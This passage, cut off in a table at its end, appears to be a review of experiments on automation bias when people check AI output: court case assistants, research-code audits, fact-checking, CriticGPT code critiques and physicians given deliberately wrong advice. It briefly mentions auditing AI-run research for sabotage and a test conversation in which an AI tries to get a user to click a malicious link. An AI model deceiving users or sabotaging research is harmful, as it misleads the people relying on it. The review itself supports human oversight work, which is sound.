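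The fixed list of questions may have protected students from omission errors, because it directed them to every requirement, regardless of what the assistant had found. Reviewers in the code-review experiment had no list and could stop once they had dealt with the supplied comments. But both groups of law students had the list, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The unaided students found about eight of the 11 most serious defects in their cases, which suggests that a list and a few extra minutes could improve court review even without AI.

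Most of the requirements also put the burden of proof on the plaintiff. If the assistant can't find evidence of the last payment, its verdict should be "Not Satisfied", so a failed search tends to cause a false alarm that a reviewer can investigate. When an auditor looking for faults in research code misses one, however, it leaves no flag and the code appears sound. Research audits could reduce this danger by asking for positive evidence, with questions like "Which lines keep the test data out of training?" instead of "Is there any leakage?" An auditor that finds no such lines then has something to report.

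An article in the legal newspaper Daily Journal argues that courts should be able to see why a system failed to flag an issue, as well as why it flagged one. A "Satisfied" verdict with citations partly meets this standard by showing which evidence the model relied on.

### Using a checklist to audit research code

The organisers of the STAI-X 2026 conference used a similar format for research code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes how an AI agent checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. For each one, the papers' authors had filled in a form with the command to reproduce it, the expected output and how closely the numbers should agree.

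The agent recorded separately whether the code ran, what problems or limits it encountered, and whether the output matched the paper. It also saved every command and its raw output, which serve the same purpose for code as quotations do for a court file. It left human reviewers to compare the figures. For 68 of the 133 items, it recorded that a full reproduction would take more time or resources than were available.

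These separate records matter because a single "pass" or "fail" would have hidden the difference between code that runs and results that are correct. Three of the 48 items where the code ran still needed clarification or repair from the authors. Of the 85 where it did not run, 68 needed neither, often because of limits the authors had already disclosed.

A research checklist needs a third verdict for items the auditor couldn't settle. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, uses "PASS", "FAIL" and "UNKNOWN", and warns reviewers that "UNKNOWN does not mean safe". It treats an unknown result on the most important checks as a provisional failure until someone runs the code.

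When the ten minutes ran out, the court experiment's website saved every item a student had left unanswered as "Satisfied". Unaided students were slower, so this rule may have made them miss more defects and exaggerated the assistant's effect on recall. It may also have saved as "Satisfied" some items they would have wrongly rejected. The rule's effect was probably small, because the timings imply that unaided students averaged less than six minutes per case, but the paper does not report how many items the website filled in.

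A checklist can also make the auditing agent search less. The STAI-X researchers repeated the audits of ten papers, three times with the authors' completed forms and three times with blank ones. For one table, the completed form told the agent to assemble the values from saved results, and the agent did so in all three audits that had the form. In one audit with a blank form, the agent traced the values back to the code that generated the data and found that this code used a different threshold from the paper's.

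If an AI research system fills in its own checklist, an auditor could miss an error in the same way. The scientist or research group should choose the questions, and the auditor should also search the parts of the work that the list does not cover. Some questions would suit almost any project, such as whether each reported number matches a saved output and how many analyses the system ran before choosing one. Other questions, such as whether a control group is suitable, can't be settled by a single passage, so the format would offer less protection, as it did for the clinicians.

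### From a simulation to a working court

Court staff have reviewed hundreds of cases and might recognise wrong verdicts that a student would accept. They also have less time and might check fewer citations. The students used the assistant in one four-hour session, which is too short to show whether people become less careful after months of mostly correct advice.

GPT-4.1 is also an older model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, which should improve results overall. But reviewers might be more likely to miss the remaining wrong verdicts because they would be rarer, as with rare cancers in screening.

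A longer trial may answer some of these questions. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding to test the Default Assistant and other tools with the Los Angeles court, and Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study of debt-collection cases there. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would need to recheck a sample of files in which both the assistant and the staff found nothing wrong.

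## Fact-checkers shown a verdict, an explanation or only the evidence

The court assistant gave students a verdict with the quotations behind it, so the experiment could not show which of the two helped. Several fact-checking experiments have tested them separately. Researchers show people a claim along with an AI's verdict, its reasoning, the evidence it found or some combination, and count how often people judge the claim correctly.

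The most detailed comparison is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people who check the accuracy of AI-written text.

### Nine versions of the same assistant

The raters had to decide whether a single sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. The researchers used 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one, and their majority label counted as the correct answer. The raters were online workers screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web themselves.

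The AI assistant was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied short quotations from the pages it found, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence score was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict.

The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the average rater judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. People therefore had the most to contribute on these sentences, which the researchers used to compare different forms of assistance.

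One group of raters worked without the assistant. Nine other groups, each with its own participants, saw different parts of its output:

- the search results alone
- the search results and selected quotations
- the verdict alone
- the verdict and confidence score
- the quotations and reasoning without a verdict (apparently two groups, one of which also saw the confidence score)
- the quotations, reasoning and verdict
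- the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score
- two opposing reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not

The instructions warned all nine groups that the assistant could be wrong.

### Accuracy when the assistant was right and wrong

| What raters saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Correct on all 280 sentences |
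|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the assistant's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict did best when the assistant was right, but they also showed the most over-reliance, which Jain and colleagues define as doing worse than unaided raters on the items that the assistant got wrong. On those items, they were about 16 percentage points less accurate than unaided raters. Adding the confidence score changed little. Raters who also saw the score were right 84% of the time when the assistant was right, and still did much worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong.

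Showing raters the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning caused a smaller but still significant drop. With the verdict alone, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The reasoning may therefore have made wrong verdicts more convincing, although the researchers did not report a direct test of this. Offering raters a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce the over-reliance.

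The search results and quotations were the only format that helped fact-checkers when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a quotation could still be useful when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from a relevant page. Evidence alone would be less safe if the assistant had picked misleading passages.

The harm from showing raters a verdict with reasoning is better established than the benefit of showing them quotations. The harm would be very unlikely to arise by chance, while the overall gain from quotations was only moderately significant (p = 0.023) and was one of nine comparisons. Raters shown quotations also did not do significantly better than most of the other assisted groups.

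Neither the search results alone nor the two opposing reports made a clear difference. The opposing reports gave raters twice as much text as any other version, and some raters may have ignored them.

### Sending only the uncertain sentences to people

The researchers also tested dividing the work between the assistant and human raters. They accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences, about one in seven. With unaided raters, accuracy on the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 80.6% for human majority votes alone. With raters who saw the search results and quotations, it was 91.3%.

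Practice probably explains part of the last two points. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the raters with quotations included people who had taken part before. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, the combined method scored almost the same with unaided raters (90.3%) as with raters who had quotations (90.5%).

The experienced raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they saw everything the assistant had produced, including its verdict and confidence score. The same could happen to scientists, who may know much more about their subject than an online worker does, because reviewers who are more accurate without help can lose more accuracy when the verdict is wrong.

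Dividing the work by confidence also leaves nobody to catch the assistant's confident mistakes. The published rates imply that it made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences the method never sent to a person. After raters with quotations judged the other 280 sentences, those 125 made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. A research group that asked its scientists to check only the doubtful findings would save them a lot of time but would need another way to find confident errors, such as checking a random sample.

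### Two suggested answers on harder questions

A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from dividing the work. Its questions came from nine sources and covered factual research, long texts, graduate-level science and signs of deception by AI systems. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the participants were again online workers. With the best way of dividing the questions, 69.3% of answers were right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

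People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain. The model's confidence also did not identify those questions. On the deception tasks, which are the closest to auditing research for sabotage, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers also tried two kinds of assistance on questions where the model had low confidence. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into subquestions, people helped with those where its confidence was low, and the model then wrote the final answer.

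| | Correct when the model was right (46 questions) | Correct when the model was wrong (76 questions) | Correct on all 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subquestions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The two suggested answers raised accuracy by a statistically significant 17.4 points when the model was right, and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but by the DeepMind definition there was none on average, because people did not become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Even a reader who checked every suggestion perfectly would gain more when the model was right, because the right answers would help and the wrong ones would do no harm.

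The two gains might not differ. The gap between them, estimated from the published intervals, is about 12 points, with a 95% range from roughly −2 to 26.

The researchers also point out that participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Some of those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong might have chosen the same wrong answer without help. This group was correct 22.0% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes right. Unaided participants were correct slightly less often, at 19.3%. People who rejected the suggestions were correct 28.9% of the time, but they may have known more or had easier questions.

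The average could still hide some harm. On 15 questions, neither suggestion was correct, and most participants with assistance answered wrongly while most without it answered correctly. The researchers describe tedious questions on which a wrong suggestion seemed to replace careful work. But each majority came from only a few people, and different people answered in each group, so some of these reversals would occur by chance.

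Fewer than a fifth of unaided answers were right here, so bad advice could do little measurable harm, as in the DiscoveryAgent trial. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, unaided raters were right about most of the sentences that the assistant got wrong.

The subquestions produced no gap between the two kinds of question, but they did not help overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they did not see its answers. However, by their own description, the interface showed the model's proposed answer to each subquestion. The model also answered about 80% of the subquestions and wrote every final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether hiding an AI's answers protects human judgement.

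In some cases, the subquestions left out the problem that people were supposed to find. One conversation contained an attempt to make a user click a malicious link, but the model's ten subquestions were about gardening, not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An audit could fail in the same way if the auditor replaced "Is this result sound?" with questions about whether each script ran.

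### Code reviews by people and CriticGPT

Before these experiments, the best-known test of AI help for people who evaluate AI output was OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on code that ChatGPT had written, with each comment attached to a quoted passage. The reviewers were contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python.

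Some contractors wrote reviews from scratch. Others started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. A third group then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT by itself. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those by people alone. A second contractor preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

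The contractors therefore seem to have contributed mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They either found few of the problems that CriticGPT had missed or lost as many by deleting correct comments. This can still be a good division of labour, because CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than unaided contractors did. But the contractors failed to remove some problems that CriticGPT had invented, and OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes made mistakes after seeing such problems.

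McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, they showed its critique to a person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found real mistakes, but the comparison exaggerates its benefit because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem. Some people may also have agreed with a persuasive false alarm.

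OpenAI tested only short code, not projects with several files. The study's main limitation for research on automation bias is that every assisted contractor saw the critic's conclusions. Jain and colleagues, however, separated conclusions from evidence. They also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, which let them detect harm that an average would have hidden.

### How much time a verdict saves

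People take longer to check a claim with only the evidence than with an explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, and others saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia.

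| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | not given here |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | not given here |

People were about as accurate overall with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and they took 60% less time with the explanation. People given both spent as long as those given only the paragraphs, but were still right less often when ChatGPT was wrong. Adding evidence to a verdict may therefore not fully undo the verdict's influence, but the difference between these two groups is uncertain because each had only 16 people.

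Showing fact-checkers ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim reduced over-reliance but also removed much of the benefit of correct explanations. This fits the weak result for opposing reports in the DeepMind study.

The time saved depends on what the reviewer would otherwise read. The Wikipedia paragraphs averaged 188 words, whereas the DeepMind assistant usually quoted a couple of sentences per source. But all nine versions of that assistant made raters slower than they were without help, and quotations slowed them more than some other formats did. A scientist who reads only the quoted lines of code might not need much extra time, but one who opens the file to read the surrounding code would.

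A more recent experiment found explanations less dangerous. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI's verdict on eight claims and two evidence documents they could open with one click. However, 83% of participants opened all the documents when there was no explanation, compared with 57% when the AI's verdict was explained and 55% when its uncertainty was explained.

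People checked less when they had an explanation, but they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. They accepted a wrong verdict 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment.

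Easy access to the evidence probably mattered. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but Warren and colleagues note that people clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Readers are more likely to check the relevant lines if an audit report shows them than if it gives only a file name.

Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a verdict, so the result does not show that verdicts are harmless. Participants who doubted the AI's verdict could also choose to do more research instead of using it. A scientist who has to decide by the end of the day whether to rerun an experiment may not have that option.

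### When a verdict is worth the risk

The DeepMind figures suggest that an auditor's verdicts help more than bare evidence only if the auditor is right more than roughly 74% of the time. Raters scored about 7 points higher with the assistant's reasoning and verdict than with quotations when the assistant was right, but about 19 points lower when it was wrong. The figures from Si and colleagues give a similar threshold of about 70%.

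The court assistant was right about 93% of the time, so its verdicts helped, as expected. But an assistant that reliable may also be more accurate than the people who read its verdicts. On the DeepMind figures, an assistant that is right more than about 76% of the time is more accurate alone than a rater using either format. Verdicts therefore produce the most accurate human judgements mainly when human judgement adds little.

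These thresholds assume that people respond the same way to a good assistant as to a poor one, which is unlikely. They also come from online workers judging whether short claims were true. In all these fact-checking experiments, people knew which claim to judge, so the results do not show whether a verdict or a quotation makes someone search less elsewhere.

A sensible policy might be to give verdicts for checks that a program can repeat exactly, and to start with the evidence when a finding depends on the auditor's interpretation. The better format could also depend on whether the scientist forms an opinion before seeing the verdict or the evidence.

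### One flag written in two ways

The two invented entries below illustrate the difference for a script that rescales measurements before training a model. If the script calculates the scaling values from both the training and test samples, information about the test data leaks into training.

> **Illustration 1: verdict and explanation.** Serious problem: test data leaked into training. `prepare.py` calculates the scaling values from all 12,000 samples before setting aside the test samples, so the reported 91% accuracy is unreliable. Confidence: high.

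> **Illustration 2: evidence only.** Which samples determine the scaling values? These are all the lines in the project that use the scaler or split the data:
>
> `prepare.py`, line 41: `scaler.fit(data)`
>
> `prepare.py`, line 47: `train, test = split(data)`
>
> `prepare.py`, line 52: `scaler.fit(train)`
>
> `prepare.py`, line 53: `train = scaler.transform(train)`
>
> `prepare.py`, line 54: `test = scaler.transform(test)`

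In this example, the flag is wrong. Line 41 uses all the samples, but line 52 recalculates the values from the training samples alone before the script rescales anything. Someone who read only the first entry would have to open the file to discover this, and the confident explanation gives them little reason to. The second entry shows them line 52, but they still need to know that its calculation replaces the one in line 41.

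Without line 52, the flag would be correct. The scientist would then learn of the problem from the first entry in a few seconds, but would have to work it out from the second, and might miss it if they did not know the software.

The second entry is useful only because it lists every line that uses the scaler. If the auditor had quoted only lines 41 and 47, a careful reader would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the auditor, and might have trusted it more because they had worked it out themselves. Where possible, an ordinary search program should therefore select the lines, so that the evidence does not depend on what the auditor already believes.

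## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice, and remedies tested

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which of an auditor's flags are wrong, so it is hard to count how many wrong ones people accept. Some researchers solve this by deliberately putting mistakes into the advice. Most of their experiments concern medicine or simple online tasks, and they mainly measure commission errors.

### Physicians given flawed diagnoses

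*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult both ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

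Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings supporting or opposing each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
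| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group's top diagnoses were about 62% accurate on the flawed cases, 29 points below the first group's. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

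Automation bias accounts for only part of this loss, because the trial compared physicians given bad advice on the flawed cases with physicians given good advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. If unaided physicians would have scored 75% on those cases, for example, bad advice would account for about 13 of the 29 points and the benefit of good advice for the other 16. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that trained physicians can be misled but not whether the training helped.

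*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers 46 physicians gave alone with those they gave after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64% of the time.

Physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, when they judged that at least one cited source supported it. In these cases they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, and those who had been right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources generously. Still, a scientist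 who opens the file cited in a flag and finds the quoted line may feel that they have checked the flag, even though they have confirmed only that the quotation is accurate.

### Online workers checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on a simpler task. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as an AI's reading of the table, and the worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of them had a wrong figure.

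The researchers randomly varied three things. Some workers had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the workers could also earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other workers' (68% against 66%), although a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics found no difference. Since only three of the seven figures were correct, a two-point gain means that the rate of rejecting correct figures fell by roughly five percentage points or more. The abstract describes the requirement as reducing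 engagement, but the overall result was closer to a trade of one kind of error for another.

Scientists may similarly avoid whichever decision takes more work. They may accept more false alarms if they have to write a rebuttal to every flag they reject, or dismiss more real problems if they have to repair every one they accept. Asking for one line of evidence either way would at least make both decisions take equal work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, and a research group could also give the repairs to someone other than the reviewer.

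Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Just 21% of workers recognized that one figure requiring specialist knowledge was correct. People who did not understand the rule therefore accepted wrong figures and rejected right ones, and more effort might not have helped them.

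### Attitude, expertise and workload

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. These differences remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

The advantage of scepticism probably depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all would have scored 43%. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the sceptics' extra rejections would have been mistakes much more often. The experiment is good evidence that sceptics catch more of an AI's errors, but weaker evidence that they are better at reviewing a reliable AI.

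*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. An AI gave each person ten correct answers and two wrong ones. Some people also saw explanations written by a language model, which had the largest effect. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. When people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6.

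*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the idea that fluent language worsens automation bias as plausible but untested. The experiment on lay people offers some direct support for the idea, since wrong answers lowered accuracy significantly more with a written explanation than without one.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong AI answers hardly affected their accuracy, but their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, bad advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead author's department, nevertheless describes the physicians' expertise as a "firewall".

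The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. Their accuracy rose to 33% with the AI, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. Physicians who seldom ranked any AI suggestion first would also seem resistant to wrong ones.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. More of the students than the experts counted as "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But each student saw only two or three wrong AI answers, so a student who would have failed those cases without the AI would also count as deferential. The study suggests that experts resist wrong advice better, as very experienced radiologists did when Dratsch and colleagues gave them wrong ratings, but it does not show how much better.

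Some studies report that specialists rarely follow wrong advice. In a trial of AI for examining lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so they adopted its error in about a tenth of the cases where they could have. That rate is still much lower than in most of the experiments with deliberately wrong advice, perhaps because pathologists could check the AI's answer against the tissue.

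*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one when the AI was wrong. They were more likely to be misled when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it. They sometimes failed to adopt correct suggestions.

Workload probably increases the risk, though none of these experiments randomly varied it in a way that resembles a deadline. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people may accept a model's output without proper checks when a task demands more thought than they have time for. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research,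 points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, but clinicians may be able to gain that benefit only by checking its output less carefully.

### Judging first and other forced pauses

Cognitive forcing functions are remedies that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

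Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who each tried two designs. The figures below are for identifying the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
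| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The pauses reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who had to pause still did much worse than people without AI. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a short wait.

*To Trust or to Think* found no overall gain in accuracy from forced pauses. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately, but about 67% of the time if they had to pause. Some people therefore seem to have rejected good advice. On these figures, forced pauses would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. The margins of error are several points wide, so the real loss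 on good advice could be close to zero or considerably larger.

People also found the designs with pauses more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide to which design protects them from wrong advice.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly among participants who do not much enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decision-making, mentions work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

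In their skin-disease experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned when participants saw the AI's answer. One group judged each image alone and then saw the AI's answer. The other started with the AI's answer and then judged the image again with the answer hidden. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, with gaps of about half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, though the physician data would also fit a difference of several points in either direction.

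Seeing the AI first increased the share of people who counted as deferential, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who saw a language model's explanation. The increase among lay people was not statistically significant. Xu, Hu and colleagues nevertheless call their findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first. That seems too strong, given that final accuracy was equal and the measure of deference is weak.

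*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar comparison in general medicine, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians received AI advice as either a first or a second opinion, and both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources.

People who form their own judgement first don't always keep it. The 46 physicians who answered alone before seeing the model's answer often gave up a correct diagnosis when they thought a source supported the wrong one. The radiologists in Pesapane's study changed correct ratings to match the AI's wrong ones nearly as often as they followed wrong ratings shown at the start.

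All these experiments asked people to judge a case that was already in front of them. A scientist reading an audit report also has to decide which files to open, and making a first pass without the report might protect that search from the report's errors better than it protects individual decisions. Nobody has tested this with audit reports, but the first pass would clearly take time that the scientist could have spent checking flags.

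### Accountability and pay

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a simulated-flight experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Accountability is one of the few remedies that have reduced both kinds of error in an experiment.

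Making people accountable worked less well on professionals. When Mosier and colleagues did this with pilots in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the experiment. It is unclear whether feeling accountable made pilots more careful or careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable.

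Professionals may already feel so responsible for their work that an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. The same could be true of scientists who put their names on a paper. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that there is "surprisingly little research" on how accountability works when people deal with machines. A research group that tries accountability as a remedy should probably hold reviewers responsible for the accuracy of their decisions, including decisions to leave something unchecked. If the group counts only the flags they resolve, reviewers have a reason to spend all their time on the report.

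Bonuses have been less promising. They helped neither the workers in the emissions experiment nor Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best on a difficult task, in which case a larger bonus would not help either.

### Warnings and training

A general warning that the aid makes mistakes is easy to give but not very effective. Wrong advice still misled Skitka's students and the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study, although both groups had been warned.

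Warnings attached to individual answers may work better. A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers reports that people rely less on wrong answers when the AI expresses uncertainty in the first person or criticises its own output. But this only helps if the AI is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong, and an AI auditor that confidently misreads a script will flag it without a warning.

*AI Watchdog* describes five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If the same holds for audit reports, an explanation that leads to a test the scientist can run in a minute would be more useful than a long argument.

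Training has clearly worked in only one experiment, Skitka's second, and there it reduced commission errors alone. It may therefore help scientists to question the flags in a report, but not to search the rest of the project.

The physician trial shows that even a much longer course does not prevent considerable error. That course spent 20 hours on language models in general. A shorter exercise in which scientists examine wrong flags from their own auditor might be more useful, but no study has compared the two.

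### Known errors mixed into the work

Another way to keep reviewers alert is to put known errors into their work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security scanners similarly add images of weapons to scans of real luggage. A research group could also use the planted errors to measure how often its reviewers miss errors.

Beck and colleagues propose scattering such checks through a task but did not test this. Their experiment came fairly close, because half the workers started with three wrong figures in a row. They caught no more of the later errors than the workers who started with three correct figures. However, nobody told them that the first figures were wrong, so a worker who accepted all three would have had no reason to become more suspicious.

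Feedback seems to help people miss fewer rare targets. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues followed up their research on simulated luggage searches by testing several ways to reduce such misses. Most failed, but people missed fewer targets when the search included short periods in which targets were common and they learned after each image whether they had been right. The benefit carried over to the periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. But it came from people becoming readier to report a target, which also produces more false alarms.

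In a research audit, adding a false flag to the report shows whether scientists accept wrong findings, while planting an error in the project and leaving it out of the report shows whether they search the unflagged parts. The second check is harder to arrange, because someone must plant a realistic error in a copy of the project and keep it out of the real one. But only that check measures *h*, the share of the auditor's missed errors that the scientist finds.

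If there are too many checks, scientists who keep encountering false flags may start to dismiss real ones, and planted errors will take time away from the project's own. Running the exercise occasionally on finished projects would avoid some of this, but might do less to keep people alert during ordinary work.

### A procedure for auditing one paper

Suppose an AI system has written a paper claiming that its new model predicts river floods more accurately than the existing one. The project has 30 code files. A scientist has three hours to check it and has been given an audit report, which they have not yet opened. The following procedure combines the more promising remedies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

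| Step | Time | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a few files and questions | 10 minutes | Extrapolated |
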